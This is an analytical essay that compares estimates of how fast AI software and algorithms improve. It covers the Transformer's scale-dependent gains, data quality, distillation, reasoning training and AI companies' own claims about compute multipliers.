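The correction is known as Chinchilla rebalancing. A developer can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times more compute would use 5.4 times more parameters and 1.9 times more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a scaling law that implies a more even split of about 2.8 times more parameters and 3.5 times more data, and they used it to design a model called Chinchilla.

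Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated the 3.7× rather than measuring it in a retraining experiment. They put both ways of dividing compute into the 2022 scaling law and worked out how much compute the better one would save. Their formula gives a saving of only 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 1.8× at 10²¹ and 7.3× at 10²³, so the old rule wasted a much larger share of compute as budgets grew. The 2022 law has an exponent of 0.154, well above the 0.093 they measured for their own Transformers, so the total combines two inconsistent scaling laws. They note that the 2022 work used a different tokenizer and different data.

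The 2026 ICML abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives a total of 6,930×, including a factor of about 2,700× that depends on scale. The November 2026 revision reduced these figures to 3,360× and 1,309×. The factor that does not depend on scale is about 2.6× in both versions, so the difference comes from the scale-dependent factor, which is extrapolated. Because the total is spread over eleven years, the yearly rate fell only from 2.23× to 2.1×.

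### How one invention can look like many

Dividing 6,930 by 2,700, or 3,360 by 1,309, gives a factor of about 2.6, or only 1.09× a year over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. This rate excludes any benefit from the Transformer or Chinchilla rebalancing, but it is too low for most small models, because the Transformer helps them too. According to the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM disappears only at around 10¹³ FLOP, the bottom of the range tested.

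| What the estimate covers | Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 1.09× |
| All tested changes, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9× | 1.21× |
| The same, plus estimates from other studies | 76× | 1.48× |
| Compute frontier, latest version | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Compute frontier, conference version | 6,930× | 2.23× |

The rates at the frontier are higher partly because training budgets grew. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers, then increase their training compute 5× a year without improving their algorithms any further. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM would grow by a factor of 5^0.39, or about 1.9, each year. A researcher who measures every new model against the LSTM would report that growth as software progress of 1.9× a year.

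Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows about 63% a year along the historical path of compute, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, a growth rate of zero. A yearly rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which older design was the baseline.

The frontier figure is also based on a training run that nobody has carried out. An LSTM that was 3,360 times less efficient than a Transformer would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match one trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At the much lower capability of a tiny model, the measured compute saving is only about eightfold. Developers with large budgets have therefore gained far more from the new architecture than those who only wanted to reproduce an old capability with less compute.

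Forethought's August 2026 analysis, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, makes a similar comparison using the paper's earlier figures. It gives a gain of 21,400× by 2025 along the compute frontier but only 155× with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting from 2017, Forethought calculates that the compute needed halved about every 7 months along the frontier and every 13 months at the fixed scale. Counting from 2012, where the paper starts, the same totals would mean gains of about 2.2× and 1.5× a year. Even the fixed-compute gain comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

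The switch from LSTMs to Transformers cannot explain the fast progress that researchers have measured on benchmarks since 2023, because the leading models were already Transformers by then. The result is much more relevant to the 2024 study of language models, whose data start in 2012.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He points out that scale-dependence might be stronger or weaker at larger scales. If the two curves became more parallel in larger runs, the Transformer's advantage at the frontier would be much smaller than the formula implies.

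Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the Transformer's and LSTM's exponents. Making the gap 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gave totals from 485× to 35,860×, or about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When the loss at that point was not fixed, the totals ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range is more informative because the wider one includes curves that no longer match the measured losses. The experiments therefore constrain the yearly rate more tightly than the total, provided that the curves keep their shape.

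Random error in the fits is small, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.001 for each exponent. Poor tuning is a bigger worry, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues concede that better settings at every size might make LSTMs scale better and narrow the gap. Their two-layer LSTMs did worse than their one-layer ones. Their Transformer exponent falls within another study's range of 0.092 to 0.106, which supports the Transformer curve. There is no comparable check on the LSTM curve, and the extrapolated total depends on it just as much.

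Ho objects that the study tests few innovations and does not measure gains from data or post-training. He considers it substantial evidence for scale-dependence but does not want to rely too heavily on one paper. Its estimate of 2.23× a year is also well below his own guess of 10×. He notes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would.

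Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues largely agree about scope. They do not claim their experiments are exhaustive, and they cover innovations only through 2023. They did not test datasets because losses on different datasets are hard to compare, and they excluded reasoning training. They defend the small scale of their runs by noting that some of the papers that first explored these innovations used only slightly larger scales. That is a fair defence of the component tests, but it does not make a curve measured below 10¹⁷ FLOP more reliable when extrapolated to 10²² FLOP.

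Their comparison with the 2024 estimate also mixes periods of different lengths. They divide 22,000 by 3,360 to get a remaining gap of 6.5×, which they suggest could come from data, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations. But the 22,000× covers only the nine years from 2014 to 2023. At the 2.83× a year that they attribute to the 2024 study, eleven years of progress would come to about 93,000×, and the gap would be about 28×.

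In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes thought it odd that the paper's early version explained almost all of the measured progress while leaving out improvements such as those that let models handle long texts. The revised total leaves a larger gap, so there is room for them. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 1.3× a year. But he relies heavily on the same paper, so his guess is not independent support for it.

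### Mixture-of-experts models at larger scale

Most of the 2.6× gain that supposedly does not depend on scale probably comes from mixture-of-experts models, which account for 2×. Multiplying that 2× by the measured 1.33× for the step from the retro to the modern Transformer gives about 2.7×. If the benefit of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, the study underestimates how much software progress depends on scale.

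Forethought argues that mixture-of-experts designs also bring larger gains at larger compute budgets, citing two studies of much larger models than those in the LSTM comparison. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7× over ordinary Transformers at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20× at 10²⁰. Both find that the gain rises with compute, but they disagree about its size, since the higher estimate is for the smaller budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite other comparisons that put it at 2× or less. Mixture-of-experts is still a plausible second example of a change that seems more valuable as budgets grow. Unlike the switch to Transformers, it could also have contributed to progress since 2023.

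In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model of fixed size to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The entries are well documented, so they can show how much faster training became and which changes were responsible. But because the size and target loss are fixed, the contest cannot show whether a change would help more in a larger run, as Gundlach acknowledges.

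### The XLab experiments

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab used larger models to test whether an innovation's gain depends on scale. They divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs and may do harm in small ones. They trained versions of GPT-2 at only two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated an innovation's gain by comparing how many steps the model needed to reach the same loss with and without it.

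| Innovation | Classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

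FlashAttention arranges the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. It reduced the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, and sparse attention computes attention between each token and only some of the others.

The study's headline gain of 3.5× applies only to the smaller model. In the larger one, the same three changes combined gave 1.8×. If the gain kept shrinking at larger sizes, these innovations would contribute little at the frontier, and "compute-independent" would be a poor label for them. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs were short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps in a full training run of the standard model.

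The results for compute-dependent innovations are weaker still. Multi-query attention mainly makes a model cheaper to run, so training loss is a poor test of its value. The figures for sparse attention are inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the baseline's 3.542, so by the study's definition its gain should be at least 1×, not the reported 0.96×. Correcting this figure would make the improvement with model size look larger, but the inconsistency makes the reported gains harder to trust.

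The researchers did not retrain the innovations they consider most important. They estimate gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models from published results. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, suggests in a summary titled *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain, based on the literature review rather than the experiments. Josephson also cautions that the team kept the data fixed, measured only pre-training loss and left out post-training.

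### What scale-dependence means for limits on training compute

Limits on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer if software progress depends on larger runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, which would steadily weaken the cap and strengthen the case for also restricting research on algorithms. If much of the measured progress came from increases in training compute, the compute needed would fall more slowly under a cap, and restricting research would be less necessary.

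Forethought adds that past rates may be a poor guide to what researchers would find with compute held constant. The experiments also support this case for a cap only for pre-training algorithms. A developer below the cap could still use better data or train on a stronger model's outputs, and neither retraining study measured how much compute that would save.

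## Gains from data, distillation and post-training

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. If software had improved 10× a year throughout, DeepSeek-V3 would get about a million times more out of its training compute than GPT-2 did. Ho finds that hard to believe in his essay for Epoch AI, because the two models differ only modestly in design. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture-of-experts and newer forms of attention and position encoding, but the retraining experiments found small gains from most such changes.

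Part of the puzzle comes from the assumed rate of progress. At 3× a year, six years of progress come to about 700×. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up since post-training became more important, so a rate of 10× today may not have held all the way back to 2019. He attributes the rest to better data and to innovations whose gains grow with scale. The clearest of these innovations, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, can't explain progress since GPT-2, which was already a Transformer.

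### Millidge's argument for data

Ho takes the case for data mainly from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Forecasters often split AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which includes everything that compute doesn't explain. Millidge wants them to count data separately because he thinks it accounts for most of that remainder over roughly the past three years.

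Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages. Now they filter the pages heavily and add synthetic text written by other AI models. They also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for success, they build environments such as exact copies of the Amazon and Airbnb websites. Millidge compares the resulting model to a child whose parents have coached it obsessively for one exam, and who will easily beat an equally able child who has never seen anything like the exam.

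Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 with almost the same architecture and training setup. He thinks matching Qwen3 using Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. But he acknowledges that Qwen3's dataset is also larger, so the comparison does not isolate data quality. He also cites Phi, a series of small models that improved greatly at a fixed size and amount of compute. His other evidence is the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, which he puts at around $1 billion each. Those revenues show that AI companies expect better data to pay off, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge calls the essay "theoretically just vibes" and acknowledges that its evidence is thin.

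Ho doubts Millidge's argument mainly because some studies that try to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. In one of them, he and his colleagues found that progress on benchmarks was no slower when they left out distilled models. This is weak evidence against Millidge, because developers often don't disclose distillation and the remaining models still benefit from filtered web pages and expert-written answers.

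Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models is harder to reconcile with Millidge's view. They found almost the same rate of progress when they included only models trained on the benchmarks' own training text, and better data can explain little of the progress among those models. If data does drive most progress, it probably does so on benchmarks and in recent years, which is close to what Millidge claims.

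### Swapping the data and the recipe

Millidge proposed training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which appeared in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a similar experiment. The researchers chose one public recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered.

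They trained combinations of these with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the resulting models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. Loss would not have been a fair measure, because the models had trained on different text.

| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

The title is fair for this experiment, but the split is less clear than the first two rows suggest. If the gains multiplied, the two changes together would give 44×, but they gave 15×. Taken at face value, adding the new recipe to the new data gains only about 1.25×, while adding the new data to the new recipe gains about 4×. If the recipe comes first, then, the two contribute about equally. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains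 88% of the variation in test scores. But gains that add in test points don't necessarily multiply when converted into compute.

Filtering may also help large models less than the experiment suggests. Small models have little capacity, so poor text harms them more. A large training run needs so much text that, after strict filtering, the developer would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Changes to the recipe may matter more at large scale, because many of them are meant to keep huge runs stable or affordable.

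The choice of benchmark matters too, because "better" data is partly data that resembles the test. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that such material does little to help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

Most of the datasets were subsets of the same web crawl, so the experiment tests filtering but not synthetic text, expert-written answers or reinforcement-learning environments, which are a large part of Millidge's case. Filtering and better recipes together gave 1.57× a year, well below 3×, and the 15× total is far below a million-fold.

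Gundlach gives data a smaller role in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He estimates from the NanoGPT speedrun that training a GPT-2-sized model on fixed data became 1.6× more efficient each year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2× when gains from data are included. He infers those gains from new versions of GPT-2 that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. The largest version matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with under 30 billion tokens instead of about 100 billion, and the smallest needed under 10 billion.

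Gundlach thinks much of this saving came from using data better. When training GPT-2, OpenAI appears to have repeated a small dataset ten times or more, and it probably did not choose the best balance between model size and data. He guesses that better data quality alone gave a 2× to 4× saving over the period, which he takes as evidence against the view that most progress comes from data. He is more sympathetic to that view for specialized tests such as FrontierMath. All these figures depend on how many tokens GPT-2 processed in training, which OpenAI never disclosed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that better data saved about 8× between GPT-2 and a modern model of similar ability.

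### Data that takes compute to make

Filtering a dataset takes little compute compared with training, but writing new text with a model can take a lot. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 forum post, describes a method by Yang and colleagues that doesn't need a stronger model to write the text. They find pairs of related documents in a dataset, train a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and use that model to write new documents for pre-training. For models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, the new documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more original text would have brought.

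That is a large gain in data efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of real text), but not necessarily in compute efficiency, because finding the pairs, training the writer and generating the documents all take extra operations. The post argues that developers will increasingly have to use more compute to gain data efficiency in this way, but it also gives an exception. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of patterns from simple simulated grids, which contain no language. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

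### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Researchers call the small model in distillation the student and the larger one the teacher. Ordinary training gives a model only the word that appeared in the text, while distillation also gives the student the teacher's probability for every other word. After "the beginning of a beautiful", for example, the teacher might give the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", and smaller ones to "future" and "story". The student can learn from all of these probabilities at once.

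In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a smaller student model to imitate BERT, an influential language model from Google. The student had half as many layers and 40% fewer parameters, and scored 77.0 on the GLUE language tasks, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Its starting parameters were copied from every second layer of BERT. Starting with random parameters instead lowered the score by 3.7 points, so some of the student's ability came directly from the compute Google had already used to train BERT.

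Ho cites an earlier Epoch AI article for the claim that DistilBERT took only 3% of BERT's training compute, a saving of thirty- to fortyfold. That figure may be wrong. Sanh and colleagues give no compute figure for BERT, but they report that DistilBERT took about 90 hours on 8 chips, while RoBERTa, a later model, took a day on 1,024 chips of the same type. DistilBERT therefore used 2.9% of RoBERTa's chip time, which suggests that the 3% is a share of RoBERTa's compute rather than BERT's. RoBERTa was trained much longer than BERT and needed more compute, so the true saving over BERT would be smaller.

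Even a correct 3% would leave out the teacher. Suppose a student matches its teacher with 3% of the teacher's compute. Counting only the student, the gain is 33×. Counting both models, the developer has used 103% of the compute that the teacher alone required, and there is no gain at all. If n students share one teacher, the gain per student is

1 / (0.03 + 1/n),

which is 7.7× for ten students and 25× for a hundred.

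Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Distillation Scaling Laws* by working out how best to divide compute between teacher and student. Distillation beats ordinary pre-training if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Ordinary pre-training is better if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student.

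When one model is distilled from another, estimates of software progress usually count only the student model's compute. This affects even the comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Ho and Arden Berg mention that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from a version of its reasoning model R1 built on the older V2.5.

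Distillation helps developers catch up more than it advances the frontier, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from unless it trains one itself. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI did this with o3, partly distilling it from the much larger GPT-4.5. In that case, the compute used to develop o3 would include GPT-4.5's training compute, though an estimate for o3 alone would omit it.

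### Post-training techniques before reasoning models

Learning from a teacher is also a post-training technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the compute efficiency gains from a range of such techniques. They looked for published cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times more compute to train, so the gain was more than 20×.

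| Technique | Compute efficiency gain | Extra training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20× on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Training on carefully cleaned science text | about 5× in science, over 67× in maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10× | 2.5% | unchanged |
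| Picking the best of 100 answers | over 26× on one maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Learning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.3% | unchanged |

Ho puts the usual gain from a single technique at 5× to 30×. The InstructGPT row shows how much this measure depends on the task. More pre-training is a very poor way to make a model follow instructions, so the gain on that task looks enormous, but it is weak evidence of how capable the model is in general. The 2.5% for learning from a larger model counts only the student's extra training and again leaves out the teacher.

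Each of these gains comes from comparing a model that uses the technique with one that doesn't, often on a single benchmark, so none is a yearly rate. Davidson and colleagues did not know how much the techniques would achieve together, or whether the gains would hold in larger models. They had low confidence in any single estimate.

### The tenfold gain from reasoning training

Ho and Berg applied the same idea to early reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute would be needed to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gain is that estimate divided by the compute for GPT-4o, which they assume OpenAI used as the starting point for o1. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain was about 9×. Across several models, on GPQA Diamond and two mathematics benchmarks, the gains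 ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute, so counting it would hardly change the result.

The range is wide partly because small differences in scores correspond to large differences in compute. Epoch AI finds that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. On that slope, a 24-point improvement is equivalent to 100× more compute.

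Much of the tenfold gain also comes from longer answers rather than better training. Ho and Berg separated the two using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. The two sources contributed about equally, at roughly 3.2× each, which multiply to 10×. Extended reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as much. Even without it, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5, so the gain from training also required more computation per answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has mainly treated reinforcement learning as a way to make long answers useful, which improves capability but raises the cost of each use of the model.

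The gain also varies by task. Claude 3.7's gain with its largest reasoning budget was four times as high on a mock AIME mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, and they barely improved on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks contain many such tasks, so 10× probably overstates the gain across all the work people want from AI.

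This tenfold gain came from one new kind of training, so it cannot be converted into a yearly rate. Dividing it by the few months between GPT-4o and o1 would imply an implausibly fast trend. Estimating the trend would require knowing the post-training compute of several generations of reasoning models, and companies don't publish enough of those figures. The only yearly estimate for post-training that Ho lists is an informal one from Anthropic. Epoch AI's list of its own work on software progress, which runs to September 2026, contains no later estimate.

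### Whether these gains are data or algorithms

People disagree about how to classify much of this progress. Byrnes counts distillation and synthetic text as data, and says that reasoning training isn't really quantifiable as efficiency. A commenter on his essay objected to both, arguing that reasoning training lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it, which is an efficiency gain in the usual sense, and that better algorithms produce better synthetic data, as with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing itself. Ho and Berg call reasoning training a major algorithmic innovation. Millidge credits data in part, because he thinks better data made models good enough to succeed at some tasks and earn rewards, which reinforcement learning requires.

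Whether reasoning training counts as an algorithm or as data doesn't affect the rate of software progress as a whole, which includes both, but it can greatly change the rate of algorithmic progress in the narrow sense. Suppose software improves 6× a year for two years, or 36× in total, with 10× coming from reasoning training and the remaining 3.6× from better text. Algorithmic progress is then 3.2× a year if reasoning training counts as an algorithm, and there is none if it counts as data. If half of the reasoning gain (on a log scale) doesn't need extended answers, and only that half counts as algorithmic, the rate is 1.8× a year.

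No experiment can settle how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the environments and how much from the algorithm, because neither is useful without the other. For forecasting, it matters more what each gain depends on. Gains from filtering the existing web will eventually run out. Ho suggests that better reinforcement-learning environments might keep software improving even without larger training runs, which would weaken the argument that a shortage of compute will hold progress back. He doesn't know how far that could go, and improvements in data might themselves need scale.

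## What the AI companies say about their own rate

AI companies could answer many questions that outside researchers have to guess at. They know how much compute they used, including for post-training, and they can train a model with and without a new method. They also use unpublished methods. A largely AI-drafted comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how much this can matter. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute, and nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained why. Byrnes replied that better data could explain this, since DeepMind had about 20 times more text from books. Whatever the cause, researchers relying on published methods would have underestimated DeepMind's efficiency.

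The same secrecy makes the companies' statements hard to check. The companies rarely publish the data behind a figure, and they use words such as "cost" and "efficiency" loosely enough to include savings from cheaper chips. They also benefit when investors and customers believe their methods are improving quickly. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. By late November it was listed, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

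The best-known figure comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), includes an estimate for post-training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) compares a new model's training compute with its predecessor's. The yearly rates for Meta's training claim and for the price of GPT-4's performance are converted from the companies' figures.

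| Kind of claim | Source | What fell or improved | Size | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Amodei, January 2025 | Cost of training to a given capability | a guess of about 4× a year | 4× |
| Training | Anthropic, May 2025 | Gain from post-training, expressed as compute | "informal estimate" of 3× a year | 3× |
| Training | Meta, April 2026 | Operations needed to match Llama 4 Maverick | over 10× | over 10× |
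| Running | Amodei, January 2025 | Price of at least GPT-4's performance | about 10× in 15 months | about 6× |
| Running | Meta, April 2026 | Tokens needed to solve some test problems | "significantly fewer" | no figure |

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei calls an innovation a "compute multiplier" if it lowers the cost of training a model to a given capability. With a 2× multiplier, a coding score that used to require a $10 million training run requires only a $5 million one. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers. Many are small (about 1.2×), some are medium-sized (about 2×), and occasionally one is very large (about 10×). He cited the rate of 1.68× a year that his team at OpenAI published in 2020, but thought progress had probably sped up significantly since then. He guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year".

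He did not explain how he got from the multipliers to the 4×. If the gains multiplied in full, a company would need two medium multipliers a year, or seven or eight small ones, to reach 4×. But gains can shrink when combined, as they did in the retraining experiments. A company that multiplies the gains from its separate discoveries could therefore overestimate its progress, unless it also compares the complete new recipe with the old one.

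The 4× may also include hardware gains. Amodei measures the gain in dollars, lists new generations of chips among the things that have the same effect as a better algorithm, and points out that the 1.68× left out "efficiency and hardware". If his guess includes cheaper computing, and hardware performance per dollar improved by 1.3× to 1.49× a year, software would account for 2.7× to 3.1× a year, which is still several-fold but noticeably lower than the figure people quote.

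Reasoning training is probably not part of the 4×, because Amodei discusses it separately as a new kind of scaling. He wrote that companies were then spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. They were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars, so the early gains are a poor guide to the later rate.

Amodei made this guess while arguing that DeepSeek's cheap training of V3 was no breakthrough because costs had been falling quickly anyway. A faster usual trend makes his competitor's achievement look less impressive, so he had a reason to prefer a high number, though that doesn't make the guess wrong.

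Amodei gives more specific evidence on running costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. The price therefore fell by about 6.3× a year, and the price of matching GPT-4 exactly should have fallen faster, because Sonnet was the better model. However, Anthropic and OpenAI may have had different markups, and the comparison does not correct for cheaper chips. Amodei also attributes such price falls to the same improvements that make training cheaper, but a developer can reduce running costs by training a smaller model for longer.

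Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not use a larger or more expensive model in any way to train 3.5 Sonnet. If that is right, distillation from a larger model, which Byrnes considers the main reason for falling running costs, cannot explain this tenfold fall.

### Whether the 4× counts some gains twice

Byrnes found Amodei's guess baffling. At 4× a year, software would have become about 16,000 times more efficient over the seven years Amodei had been working on Transformer language models. Byrnes could attribute only a small part of that gain to better architectures and optimizers. He thought methods for handling long texts might have contributed, but doubted that they added another 100×. He concluded that much of the rest must come from engineering that gets more out of the chips, and that Amodei was probably counting some of it twice.

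His main example concerns utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Anthropic starts at 60%. It then buys more chips, which exchange data too slowly, and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers bring it back to 60%, and the company records a 1.5× multiplier.

Suppose Anthropic doubled its number of chips and, after an engineering repair, could perform twice as many operations per second as at the start. If it recorded 2× for the new chips and another 1.5× for the repair, it would calculate a threefold increase. The mistake comes from measuring compute by the number of chips. If the company instead counted the operations the chips actually performed, it would record 1.33× when the new chips arrived and 1.5× after the repair, which correctly multiply to 2×.

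In Byrnes's other example, Anthropic buys chips that calculate faster with less precise numbers. Its staff adapt the training method so that the lower precision does little harm, and the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3. Anthropic might call this an algorithmic gain, while an outsider would see chips that do more operations per dollar. A forecaster who multiplied Anthropic's software rate by a separate hardware rate would count the 1.3× twice.

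Neither kind of work lowers the number of operations needed to train a model, so neither is software progress in the strict sense. Both also have limits, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. The commenter who brought up Gopher collected published utilization figures for large training runs, including 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for MegaScale in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Even the rise from 30% to 55% in five years is only about 1.13× a year. If engineering of this kind makes up much of Amodei's 4×, he must be counting repairs like the one in Byrnes's example.

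Byrnes has no evidence about how Anthropic calculates its rate. He says that he has never trained a language model, feels odd lecturing Amodei on the subject and is still confused about what Amodei meant. His examples show how a company could overstate its rate, but not that Anthropic did.

One commenter replied that Amodei was estimating only the current rate, so nobody should extend it back over seven years. The essay partly supports this. Amodei gave 4× as the number "today", but later called it the "historical trend" and referred to cost decreases in 2023 and 2024. If software improved 4× a year in those two years and 1.68× in each of the five before, the total would be about 210×, compared with 16,000× if it improved 4× in all seven.

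Byrnes reworded his essay slightly but kept most of the objection. He would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy discoveries left to make. He also argues that if "every once in a while" means companies have found three of the very large multipliers, those alone would give 1,000×. He therefore thinks Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, or about 3.1× a year. The commenter suggested that many more people now work on the problem, perhaps with some help from AI. That reply weakens Byrnes's argument from the seven-year total, but it doesn't address double-counting, which could inflate a single year's rate just as easily.

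Another commenter had assumed that compute multipliers obviously include better data, because developers use algorithms to filter text, as with FineWeb-Edu. Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording suggests otherwise, since his examples are architectural changes and more efficient use of hardware. Including data would make 4× easier to believe, but better public recipes and datasets together gave small models only 1.57× a year. To reach 4×, another 2.5× a year would have to come from unpublished methods, private data, gains that appear only in large runs, or savings that aren't software progress.

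Ho's essay for Epoch AI is more favourable to Amodei and treats his guess of 4× as consistent with the other estimates. Any figure from about 2× to 20× would also be consistent with them. An insider's guess adds some support for the claim that progress is several-fold, but without a definition of what the guess includes, it doesn't help in choosing between 3× and 10×.

### Anthropic's estimate for post-training

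Anthropic gave its figure in a footnote to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company needed a baseline for the normal speed of AI progress so that it could define a dramatic acceleration. It estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35× a year from early 2018 to early 2024:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35.

The 2.8× comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models. Only the 3× is the company's own figure, which it calls an "informal estimate" and does not explain. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the same footnote from an earlier version of the policy, apparently the October 2024 version.

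Another passage in the policy is a good reason not to treat the 3× as a measurement. Anthropic had promised to retest its models after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. It counted these improvements in months because it did not yet have "a metric to estimate the impact of these improvements more precisely". Ho doubts that anyone meant the 3× estimate to be taken seriously.

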